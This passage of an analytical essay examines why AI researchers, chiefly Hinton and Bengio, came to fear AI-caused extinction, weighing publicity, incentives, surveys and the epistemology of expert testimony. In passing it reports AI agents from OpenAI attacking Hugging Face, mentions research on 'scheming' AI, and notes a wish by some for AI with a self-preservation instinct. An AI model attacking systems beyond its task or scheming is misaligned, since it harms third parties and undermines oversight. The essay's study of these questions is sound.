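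Andrew Ng's case shows how attention can lead someone to examine an idea without accepting it. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In June 2023 he told Heaven that he was keeping an open mind and talking to people to learn more, and that rapid progress had led scientists to rethink the risks. He was still unworried at the end of the year.

### What the signatories of the pause letter believed

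In spring 2023 two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked some of the pause letter's first signatories why they had signed (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). They emailed the first 100 signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions from 143 emails, 21 through interviews and the rest through written forms. The contributors included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

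Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several did not think a pause was the right step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read all of it.

The signatories mainly wanted to attract attention. Some wanted to give developers an excuse to slow down without seeming to fall behind, and others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Baeza-Yates signed because the prominence of the main signatories gave the letter "a potential for public impact". He joined partly because of who else had joined, but this wasn't an information cascade, because the famous names convinced him that the letter would get noticed, not that it was right.

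According to Struckman and Kupiec, a large majority of contributors did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. "Doomsday is not upon us," Vardi said. Most mentioned job losses, and many were worried about misinformation, fraud, or a few companies gaining too much power. James Koppel, a software researcher, was an exception. He thought people should not build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

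The sample is small, and the students acknowledge its bias. Three-quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute. Most of the interviews took place in late April or early May, after weeks of public argument about the letter, and some signatories may have wanted to distance themselves from its more dramatic passages. Even so, several had clearly signed a document they largely disagreed with, so we can't infer what someone believes from their signature alone.

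A signature can still be some evidence that a researcher fears extinction. Suppose 1,000 researchers see the letter and 100 of them fear extinction. Half of those 100 sign it, and so do a tenth of the other 900, so 50 of the 140 signers fear extinction. Knowing only that a researcher signed therefore raises the probability that they fear extinction from 10% to about 36%. Someone who assumed that all 140 feared extinction would be wrong about most of them, and might become worried because so many experts seemed to agree. An information cascade could then begin with beliefs that most of those experts never held.

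The Center for AI Safety tried to avoid this ambiguity by writing "extinction" in its statement instead of "existential risk." Hendrycks told Heaven that "existential risk" would have been like a Rorschach test because people understand it so differently. Someone worried only about misinformation would have had much less reason to sign a statement about extinction.

Not signing a letter is also weak evidence about a person's beliefs. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Hinton did not sign the pause letter but signed the extinction statement two months later, as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted. Altman had objected that the pause letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Hinton was still at Google when it appeared, and he thought a pause "utterly unrealistic", according to The Star's *AI pioneer says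 its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023). In 2018 he had objected to Google's work with the US military but did not join the more than 4,000 colleagues who signed a letter of complaint, as The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023) reported.

### Which came first for Hinton and Bengio?

Hinton's February email shows that his concern began before the open letters, and Bengio was already worried when he signed the pause letter. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, written soon afterward, Bengio gave "unexpected acceleration" as his reason for signing and said he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier.

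TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. His reaction sounds quicker there than in his own account, in which he began by looking for ChatGPT's mistakes, so the magazine may have compressed the story. In both versions, his views had begun to change before there was an open letter to sign.

An information cascade is a poor explanation of how Hinton and Bengio became worried. Both men had known about earlier public warnings for years, and they had far more private information about neural networks than most people who might have copied them. Once the two had spoken, their example could have influenced others, because a warning from two founders of the field is harder to dismiss than one from a philosopher or a businessman. But researchers' estimates of extinction risk were flat in October 2023, which suggests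 that relatively few followed them on that question.

### How much can one event persuade people?

A study at Harvard gives a rough idea of how much an audience's views can change in an hour. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke there for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that models trained on human writing may be easier to align with human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

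In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched anonymous answers to the same questions from before and after the event for 89 of about 180 attendees. One question used AI Impacts' wording about extinction or similar disempowerment, but asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times.

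People who knew less about the subject were more likely to raise their estimates:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most. We would expect this if publicity mainly affects people who haven't thought much about a subject. In 2023, most machine learning researchers were experts on neural networks but new to arguments about extinction, so they might have been easier to persuade than one would expect from their credentials. Hinton and Bengio, however, had encountered those arguments years before.

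The audience was not typical, though. Their median estimate was already about 50% when they arrived, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, which had no comparison group. Some people may have given higher answers because they had just heard an hour of alarming arguments. Kestin and Soares asked their questions immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the change lasted a week. The study also can't separate social influence from persuasion by good arguments, because the audience got both at once.

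### When attention fell and came back

If publicity had been keeping researchers worried, their concern should have weakened when the publicity turned against them. By late 2025, people were talking about an AI bubble, and many users were disappointed by OpenAI's new model, GPT-5. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, said, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." A journalist writing for MIT Technology Review interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell.

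Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that the people interviewed still thought AI able to do whatever people can do was possible and very dangerous. Most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year. That is roughly the right response to a disappointing model, which is a reason to expect powerful AI later but not to think it safer. Russell said his case had never depended on such AI being imminent. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said it would be a huge deal if it arrived at any time in the next 30 years.

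This is better evidence about Hinton, Bengio and Russell than about worried researchers in general. The journalist chose some of the best-known people in AI safety, which would have left out a researcher who had quietly stopped worrying in 2024. Bengio became more optimistic during 2025, but he attributed this to his research on safer AI, not to the change in political mood.

Attention returned suddenly in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that his post received over 110 million views. Lichtenberg compared this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. All three warned that companies were seriously mishandling AI.

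Lichtenberg suggests that the public was more receptive in September because so many people had turned against data centres that year, and that chance may also have contributed, since arbitrary events often start cascades. Support from Coxon's colleagues probably helped too. Similar warnings got very different amounts of attention, so the heavy coverage in 2023 doesn't show that the arguments had become much stronger that year.

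The surge seems to have revealed existing concern more than it created new concern, at least inside the AI companies. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their words in the press but "express fear privately" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, said that employees were generally more concerned the more senior they were (The Next Web, *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*). If they are right, preference falsification continued long after the extinction statement, with senior people understating their fear in public. But outsiders can't check what Coxon heard in private, and he was trying to raise the alarm.

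Not everyone described the concern as long-standing. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment research, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. In a survey that Sandle reported in November, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development. This result is hard to interpret because by then researchers could have been reacting to the September publicity, to the July attack on Hugging Face, or to both.

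## Did status, money and career interests discourage concern before 2023 and reward it afterwards?

If senior people at AI companies understate their fears in public, the obvious explanation is that they want to protect their jobs. Worried researchers have long said that before 2023, colleagues across their field did not want to hear about extinction because they had careers to build. Critics of the warnings say that since 2023 worrying has brought fame, grants or favourable laws. Under Bloor's symmetry principle, we should test both accusations in the same way.

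### How AI researchers received the early warnings

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, learned about deep learning in 2012 through Hinton's online lectures and went to Montreal to study under Bengio. He was already worried that AI could cause human extinction. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry, but found that nobody was really thinking about it. He said that for most of his time in the field, the subject was taboo and researchers "feared for their careers" if they raised it.

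Krueger has also described his student years in more detail. Early on, a labmate asked over drinks what would happen once someone built superhuman AI. Krueger said that it would eat the earth, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the press coverage annoyed most AI researchers. Bengio said that people read too much science fiction. He played down the fears in an interview on Radio Canada and sent it to his group's mailing list. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

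That discussion doesn't fit well with a taboo. Krueger, then a master's student, contradicted his supervisor in front of the whole group, the supervisor argued back at length, and Krueger later became a professor at the same university. But he may have been unusually bold, and students too afraid to speak would have left no emails.

Russell was harder to ignore than a student, since he had co-written the main AI textbook and had been speaking about the danger since 2013. According to Krueger, deep learning researchers dismissed him as part of "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before machine learning. They had some reason to distrust researchers from the older schools, who had been wrong about neural networks for decades. But Russell's argument does not depend on how engineers build the machine, so his choice of methods was not a reason to reject it. If Krueger remembers this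 correctly, it is a fairly clear case of researchers rejecting an argument because of who made it.

Krueger thinks the timing mattered too, because deep learning had only just won recognition and its leaders would not have enjoyed hearing that their success might be dangerous. This is plausible and fits Hinton's admission in 2015 that he found discovery irresistible, but it is hard to check.

Some of the suspicion was better founded. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* explains that many researchers on alignment (getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values) published on LessWrong instead of submitting their work for peer review. LessWrong is a web forum that also hosted unsubstantiated claims. Academics who ignore arguments published outside academic venues will miss a few good ones, but they save a lot of time. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies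 the inner workings of neural networks, compared the suspicion to being wary of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

The stigma weakened over the years. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that linked the subject to ordinary machine learning, came out in 2016, and a leading conference held its first workshop on AI safety. After that, Krueger found other researchers polite but strangely uninterested. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) describes a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California that produced principles for AI, which several thousand AI researchers signed. When *AI Development for the Public Interest* came out in 2021, AI safety still had no conference of its own, but the big conferences regularly held workshops on it.

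"Taboo" therefore seems too strong a word for the later years, at least for AI safety in general. A researcher could attend a workshop or sign a list of principles without much risk. Saying that AI might kill everyone was more awkward, and not only among researchers. In *Facing AI extinction*, written in April 2023, Krueger described how the White House press secretary couldn't hold back her laughter when asked about the possibility.

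Krueger has a stake in this question. He told the parliamentary committee that he had initiated the extinction statement, and he has since founded a non-profit called Evitable, which he discussed on the podcast For Humanity. It helps his cause if his unworried colleagues were avoiding the subject rather than disagreeing with him for good reasons, so his emails from the time are better evidence than his memories.

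### Weak systems as a reason for calm

The weakness of AI systems before 2023 also gave researchers a reason for calm that was unrelated to their careers. Nicholas Carlini, who then worked at Google, went to a dinner that OpenAI held in San Francisco after creating GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, because he thought OpenAI's caution about the model was unreasonable and wanted to say so. He later wrote that he had been right, but for the wrong reasons. GPT-2 harmed nobody only because it was so incompetent, and the people who said that future models of this kind could do harm had the better argument.

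GPT-2's weakness was a decent reason to expect human-level AI to take a long time, but hardly any reason to think that such AI would be safe when it arrived. Carlini attended as Google's representative, so a critic could easily claim that an interest shaped his opinion, but the model's quality explains it well enough.

Scientific training may also have encouraged silence. In his August 2023 essay, Bengio recalled a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi gave it a 10% chance and thought the conservative response was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. A machine learning researcher with Fermi's attitude could put the chance of extinction at 5% in an anonymous survey and never mention it at a conference, even if they didn't fear anyone's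 reaction.

We can partly separate the effect of stigma from the effect of weak AI systems, because the stigma began to ease years before the systems became impressive. If fear of ridicule had been stopping researchers from believing that powerful AI was near, they should have predicted earlier dates as the subject became more respectable after 2016, but their predictions in the AI Impacts surveys hardly changed until after ChatGPT. Respondents answered anonymously, so they had little reason to hide their opinions. Stigma probably affected what researchers said, and perhaps what they chose to read, more than when they expected powerful AI.

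It is an even poorer explanation of why Hinton and Bengio were calm. A student might have kept quiet for fear of what Bengio would think, but Bengio led one of the best deep learning groups in the world and had a Turing Award from 2019. If self-interest kept him calm, it was more likely through a wish to think well of his own work, a wish he has described himself.

### Fame and pride

After the extinction statement, critics began to ask what its signatories had to gain. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made several such charges in the magazine Undark in 2023, including that talk of extinction raises the status of the people closest to AI, presumably because everyone then has to consult them. He knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were genuinely worried, but he was almost certain that social and market forces had also influenced the statement.

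The prospect of fame could have influenced anyone whom journalists started calling for comment in 2023, and they called Hinton and Bengio more than most. But Hinton's private email to Grosse could not have made him famous, and Bengio's views had begun to change before he signed any public statement. Fame may have rewarded both men for continuing to warn, and it would have made backing down embarrassing, but it came too late to explain why they started to worry. Opposing the warnings could also bring fame, as it did for LeCun, who became widely known as their leading critic.

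Calo also charged that "Doomsaying is great marketing," because a technology that could end human existence must be very powerful. Companies that sell AI have the most to gain from such marketing. In *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders made a similar charge against Hinton and Bengio personally. They wrote that the two researchers had argued for years with people who doubted that computers could match the human mind, and now seemed "deeply invested in the idea that there is no limit" to what their creations could do.

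The temptation Schneier and Sanders describe is real, because people who have defended an unpopular idea for decades like to see it succeed. But Hinton and Bengio were just as proud of deep learning in 2019, when Bengio still thought human-level AI was far off. LeCun also defended deep learning when it was unpopular and shared the Turing Award with them, and he doesn't think language models will reach human-level AI at all.

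It isn't obvious which conclusion would have flattered them, either. For Bengio, being impressed by GPT-4's reasoning meant admitting that he might have overrated his own recent ideas about what deep learning lacked. Hinton had just proposed a more brain-like way to train networks when he concluded that ordinary digital ones might be better than brains. (A determined critic could reply that the ordinary ones also depend on Hinton's work.)

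### Money from worried donors

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* attributes the growth of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk to three donors: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. It adds that the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021. It criticises journalists for quoting warnings about AI without telling readers who funds the organisations behind them.

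Transformer reported that one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which gave Transformer a reason to play the subject down, but its article is quite critical of how close the donors and researchers are.

This charge applies best to people who are still choosing a career. Applications to MATS, a programme that matches new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Some applicants may be drawn by money and others by the evidence or their friends, and we can't work out how many are in each group from the number of applications. A researcher who mainly wanted money would have done better at an AI company. The average doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth of OpenAI's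 median technical salary.

The timing also doesn't fit an explanation based on money, because Hinton and Bengio became worried in 2023, just after work on AI risk had lost one of its biggest donors. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the fund through which he had supported this work soon closed.

### How the AI safety community builds careers and knowledge

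Donors could have a larger effect indirectly, through the community they support. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton studied how this community develops and maintains itself. They argue that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people who study existential risk, have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. According to Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, they analysed four areas of its activity:

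- web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- research papers on AI safety
- prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues imagine an undergraduate who wants to use computer science ethically. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* with its members, and finds web forums about the future of AI. The discussions there lead to a job at a company that builds language models. In the evenings the student reads papers from the same forums about how to make the models safer. Forecasts can make this work seem urgent, and newcomers can win prize money for working on problems the community has chosen. By then most of the student's friends and colleagues are worried about AI risk too, and the student would have a lot to lose by giving up that worry.

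This convincingly describes how a belief can spread and last. But Ahmed and colleagues did not set out to compare AI safety with other fields, and many other fields would look similar. Deep learning also has meeting places, career paths and contests, and Hinton owes part of his reputation to a contest he won in 2012. A community's support for a belief doesn't show whether its members would have reached it without that support.

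Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruists' work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. They found that the movement aims to direct research and to redraw the boundaries of expert communities. This could affect which problems scientists study, but effective altruist funding can't by itself discredit the conclusions of AI safety research, just as it doesn't cast doubt on whether tropical diseases exist.

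Asking how well a community checks its own claims is more informative. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim, although nine openly discussed their limitations or the remaining risks. This was a small pilot study with a single coder and no comparison papers from other parts of AI. Still, a close-knit field with few outside checks could remain mistaken for a long time. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on "scheming" AI to the ape-language studies of about 50 years ago, in which a small group of enthusiasts read too much into what the animals did.

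In early 2023, Hinton's and Bengio's careers did not depend on grants, prizes or advice from effective altruist institutions. Hinton was near retirement and worked for Google, and Bengio had been a leading researcher since before effective altruism existed.

The community did influence Bengio through its ideas. He had supervised and argued with Krueger, whom he thanks in his August essay, and he had evaluated Russell's book before publication. In 2023 he began to read more about AI safety, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made him want to know how dangerous such systems might become. Other people had already spent years writing about this, some of them with money from worried donors, and without that money there might have been less for him to read. But he still had to judge whether the arguments were good, and his income did not depend on his conclusion.

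Yoshua Bengio has had a financial reason to stay worried about AI since he launched LawZero in 2025, because the non-profit needs donors and people who fear AI are the obvious ones to ask. That incentive can't have influenced him in 2023.

### Regulation that favours large companies

Ng was not the only critic who suspected large companies of wanting regulations that would hurt their competitors. Schneier and Sanders argued that the regulations Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were asking for would be expensive to follow, and that this would be less of a problem for a leading company than for a start-up.

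Calo expected almost the opposite, that a public fixated on extinction would ask companies for little more than vague white papers and workshops, and would not press them on bias, surveillance and lost jobs. He pointed out that Altman had signed the extinction statement but had warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if the rules there became too burdensome. Both charges could be true if a company wanted strict rules for its rivals and easy ones for itself. But evidence for one often counts against the other, because the first implies expensive regulation and Calo's implies weak regulation.

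Both versions could apply to the company heads who signed the statement. Neither fits Hinton very well, since he had left the industry and did not think a pause would work. They fit Bengio even less, since he does not seem to have been trying to help the large companies. In May 2023 he called the competition between technology companies over AI "unhealthy", as Fortune (2023) reported. In 2024 he praised SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced models, for its requirements on transparency and liability. According to Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*, nearly all of the US technology industry opposed the bill, which the governor then vetoed.

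A company can also profit from a warning that someone else gives sincerely. The profit could explain why its executives repeat the warning, but not why the other person believes it.

### What it cost to speak

Bengio's concern mainly hurt how he saw his own work. He told TIME that it was as if you thought you had acted well all your life, and then somebody told you that you had been building a bomb. In his 2023 FAQ on catastrophic risks, he wrote that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry". If people tend to believe what they want to be true, this wish should have kept him calm. The remark is only weak evidence of what he wanted, because people who predict disasters often say they hope to be wrong, and saying so makes them sound more reasonable. But it is plausible from someone who was questioning a research programme he had followed for almost a decade.

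Hinton and Bengio also had to disagree publicly with LeCun and other colleagues, and Bengio called the arguments on social media "terribly polarizing". Hinton gave up a senior job, though he might soon have left it anyway. He has mostly denied regretting his life's work.

These losses were small compared with what a younger researcher might have risked. A professor with a Turing Award doesn't need good references, and a retired professor can't be denied promotion. Messeri explained in the same way why senior earth scientists were the first to accept that continents move.

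Suppose a field has 100 senior and 100 junior researchers, and 20 in each group are privately worried. If ten of the worried seniors speak publicly but only one of the worried juniors does, newspapers will report mostly on worried seniors. Readers may then conclude that experience makes researchers worried, although the same number in each group are worried.

Hinton and Bengio had little to lose by speaking, which helps to explain why the best-known warnings of 2023 came from them instead of from their students. It doesn't explain what the two believed. Bengio was nearly as secure in 2020, when he gave no such warning. LeCun and Ng were eminent too, and they used their freedom to say the opposite.

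### The same interests can explain either position

Most of the interests in this dispute could make a researcher either calm or worried.

| Interest | How it could make a researcher calm | How it could make a researcher worried |
|---|---|---|
| Pride in one's work | It is painful to think that the work may be destructive | It is flattering to think that the work is powerful |
| Standing with others | Colleagues may think that worried people are strange | The public may see worried people as brave and wise |
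| Research money | Companies pay well for more capable AI | Some donors pay for work on AI safety |
| An employer's profits | Fear could lead to rules that cost the company money | Fear could lead to rules that cost its rivals more |

Knowing that Bengio was proud of his work would not have helped anyone predict whether he would be worried at the end of 2023, so his worry is no evidence that pride was the cause. A critic who uses pride to explain both Bengio's calm in 2019 and his alarm in 2023 has explained neither, because the critic could have given the same explanation if the order had been reversed. The same objection applies to worried people who say that their colleagues are protecting their salaries.

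An interest is a better explanation when it makes a prediction that could have failed. Two such predictions concern what researchers said. If working at Google made Hinton hold back, he should have said more after he left, and he did. If stigma kept researchers quiet, anonymous surveys should have found more concern than people expressed at conferences, and they seem to have done so.

Interests explain less well what people believed. If LeCun was calm because he worked at Meta, he should have become more worried after leaving, but he did not. There is also no sign that Bengio's money or fame increased before he changed his mind, as we would expect if he had been following either. His wish to think well of his work may have delayed the change, as he says, but he still had that wish when he accepted the evidence.

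### Incentives in 2026

Incentives now differ a lot between universities and AI companies. Saphra told Transformer that AI safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, so a student can now be interested in it without seeming strange. Inside the companies, researchers have become less free to publish since about 2022. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be were much easier to get approved than claims about its downsides. Company leaders still warn of catastrophe in general terms, so employees may be able to give vague warnings but not specific ones.

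In October 2026 OpenAI publicly defended firing three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported both sides. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit it had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

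This is hard to judge from outside, because OpenAI gave few details and the three naturally want to present their dismissal in the best light. But the effect on their former colleagues may not depend on who is right. An employee who hears that a safety researcher lost his job over contact with an outside evaluator could decide to tell evaluators less. The three said they feared this, and wrote that communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement at the company. They also fared worse than Hinton, who chose when to leave.

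Other worried researchers, such as Coxon, have left by choice. On 8 October Bengio urged staff who prioritise safety to leave the companies that build the most advanced AI models.

If many of them follow his advice, it will become harder to tell how employers affect beliefs. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 300 of them worried, and half of the worried ones leave. The worried share of the remaining staff falls from 30% to about 18%, although nobody has changed their mind. A later survey would find less worry among the company's researchers, and many people would conclude that their salaries had made them less worried.

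## Does the cause of a researcher's change affect how much weight the warning deserves?

Critics who trace a researcher's warning to fame, friends or a salary usually want readers to take it less seriously. Whether readers should depends on how they use the warning. Someone who has checked Hinton's reasons for themselves needs to know very little about him, but someone who is worried only because a famous scientist is worried needs to know how he became worried.

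### The genetic fallacy and its limits

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim merely because of its origin. If a historian proved that Bengio became worried only because his friends had, that would not change how dangerous future AI systems will be.

The cause of a belief matters when we treat the belief as evidence. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is sometimes right, but its reading is not evidence about the weather because it would show 20 degrees anyway. Similarly, if a researcher would have become worried whether or not AI was dangerous, the worry has a likelihood ratio of 1. Anyone who raised their estimate of the risk from 10% to 25% because of that researcher should go back to 10%, not to zero, because an uninformative warning is not evidence of safety.

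A debunking argument tries to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. White (2010) begins *You just believe that because* with a harmless explanation of where a belief came from. He believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. If Hinton became worried because PaLM explained a joke, that might also be both a cause of his worry and a reason for it.

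The harder cases are those in which the cause of a belief has no bearing on whether it is true. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction about meaning, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having studied at Oxford was no reason to think the distinction sound.

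In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) discusses White's response that any real problem here comes from something else, such as disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry because intelligent people at Harvard think he is wrong, and his own history gives him no further reason to. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same beliefs, nobody would disagree, but people who found out would still have good reason to doubt those beliefs.

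Vavova gives an example of when such a discovery should matter. You take part in an experiment, read some data about pet therapy for elderly patients, and conclude that it works. The experimenters then tell you that they used hidden images to make half the participants misread the data, and that they can't say which half you were in. You can't reasonably reply, "Pet therapy works, and I believe it does, so I must have been in the unaffected half," because that relies on the belief in question. She concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken.

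To discount a researcher's warning, a critic has to show both that publicity influenced the researcher and that this kind of influence makes mistakes more likely. Publicity that led someone to spend weeks testing a chatbot would probably make them more accurate, while agreeing with colleagues to avoid an argument would not. A worried researcher can't answer the critic by saying they were lucky to have worried friends because AI is dangerous, since that assumes the conclusion in dispute. LeCun would make the same mistake if he told a similar critic that he was lucky to have calm friends because AI is controllable.

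Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, argues that some of these worries go away if the same evidence allows more than one rational response. Perhaps the evidence in 2023 allowed both Hinton's alarm and LeCun's calm. This might reassure the two of them, but it is a problem for everyone who wants to learn from them. If both responses were reasonable, and temperament or friends settled which one a person had, then that person's response is weak evidence about the danger.

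### Reasons that outsiders can check

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He distinguishes statements that only experts can check from those that a layperson can check too.

Bengio has made both kinds of claim. Few people can judge his claim that GPT-4 came closer to deliberate reasoning without any new ingredient. But in an autumn 2023 interview, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, he also argued that even if researchers learned to build safe AI, somebody could use the same methods to build an unsafe one. Some would do it for criminal or military purposes, he said, and a small minority want AI to have its own interests and an instinct to preserve itself. Because this is a claim about people, readers can judge it about as well as Bengio can, and its strength doesn't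 depend on who made it.

Laypeople have to rely on testimony for claims they can't check. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence about whom to trust, and none of them clearly favours either side here.

| Evidence about the experts | Hinton and Bengio compared with LeCun |
|---|---|
| How well they answer each other's arguments | Both sides have replies, and each side finds the other's unconvincing |
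| How many other experts agree | Most researchers give extinction some probability, but few call it their main worry |
| Credentials | All three shared the Turing Award |
| Interests | Each has had incentives in both directions |
| Past record | All three were surprised by some later progress, and there has been no AI catastrophe to predict |

Goldman thinks a layperson can learn something from watching experts debate. If one expert can rebut every point and the other can rebut none, the first probably knows more, although a practised debater can give the same impression without knowing more. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, questions whether such clues reliably improve laypeople's judgements. That doubt seems justified for the three laureates, whose disagreement even specialists find hard to settle.

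### What a second warning adds

Agreement between experts is the strongest evidence when each would have noticed the other's mistake. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each of two experts has a 60% chance of warning you if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't, so a warning from either one is three times as likely if the danger is real.

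After the first warning, the odds are 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If the second expert judges independently and also warns you, the odds triple again to 9 to 9, or 50%. If the second expert just repeats whatever the first one says, the second warning leaves the probability at 25%.

| How the second expert decides | Likelihood ratio of the second warning | Both warnings together | Chance that the danger is real |
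|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 3 | 9 | 50% |
| Equally likely to judge independently or to copy | 1.33 | 4 | 31% |
| Always copies | 1 | 3 | 25% |

The middle row shows that a moderate amount of copying removes most of a second warning's value. Once the first expert has warned you, a second expert who copies half the time has an 80% chance of warning you too if the danger is real (half of 60% plus half of 100%) and a 60% chance if it isn't, a ratio of only 1.33.

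Goldman proves more generally that a second expert's agreement adds no evidence if they are just as likely to follow the first expert when the first is wrong as when the first is right, even if they follow only 40% of the time. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the underlying principle is not generally true and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement could be informative, for example, if they are selective about whom they follow. If a good engineer has ignored five alarmists and then repeats the claims of a sixth, that is some evidence that the sixth is worth listening to.

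Talking to each other doesn't necessarily make experts less useful, either. Goldman allows that a second expert's agreement adds weight if that expert looked for flaws in the first expert's reasons and found none. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, adds that two experts can sometimes rule out a mistake together that neither could have ruled out alone, which makes their opinions more closely linked but also more reliable. For Wright, it matters that experts use their own judgement and bring different knowledge. Ten identical experts would be like one expert checking the same evidence ten times, even if they never spoke to one another.

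### How independent were Hinton and Bengio?

Bengio told TIME in August 2023 that he and Hinton had reached the same or very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". The dates fit this account. Hinton wrote his worried email to Roger Grosse in February, Bengio's views changed over the same winter, and Bengio signed the pause letter before Hinton had said much in public. Neither seems to have become worried merely because the other had, although we have only Bengio's word that they hadn't discussed it.

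Bengio later credited Hinton's Cambridge talk in May with explaining why digital systems would soon surpass people after matching them. The argument concerned how neural networks learn, so Bengio was well able to find a flaw in it, and his agreement deserves some weight. It would deserve more if he had not already been worried when he heard the argument, because worried people tend to be less demanding of arguments that support their worry.

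Hinton and Bengio's common background probably reduces their independence more than their conversations do. They had spent decades in the same small field, both had long believed that learning networks could become intelligent, and in the winter of 2022–23 they were judging the same few models. Goldman points out that experts in one field often have common influences even when they don't affect each other directly. If Hinton overestimated how much the models understood because their language was fluent, Bengio could easily have made the same mistake. In terms of the illustration, their two warnings together are probably worth more than 3 but well short of 9.

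On Wright's account, a warning from someone with a different background should add more weight. Stuart Russell came from an older school of AI, and his argument about machines with fixed goals doesn't depend on neural networks. But Russell isn't a completely independent source, because Bengio's concern about control came partly from Russell's book.

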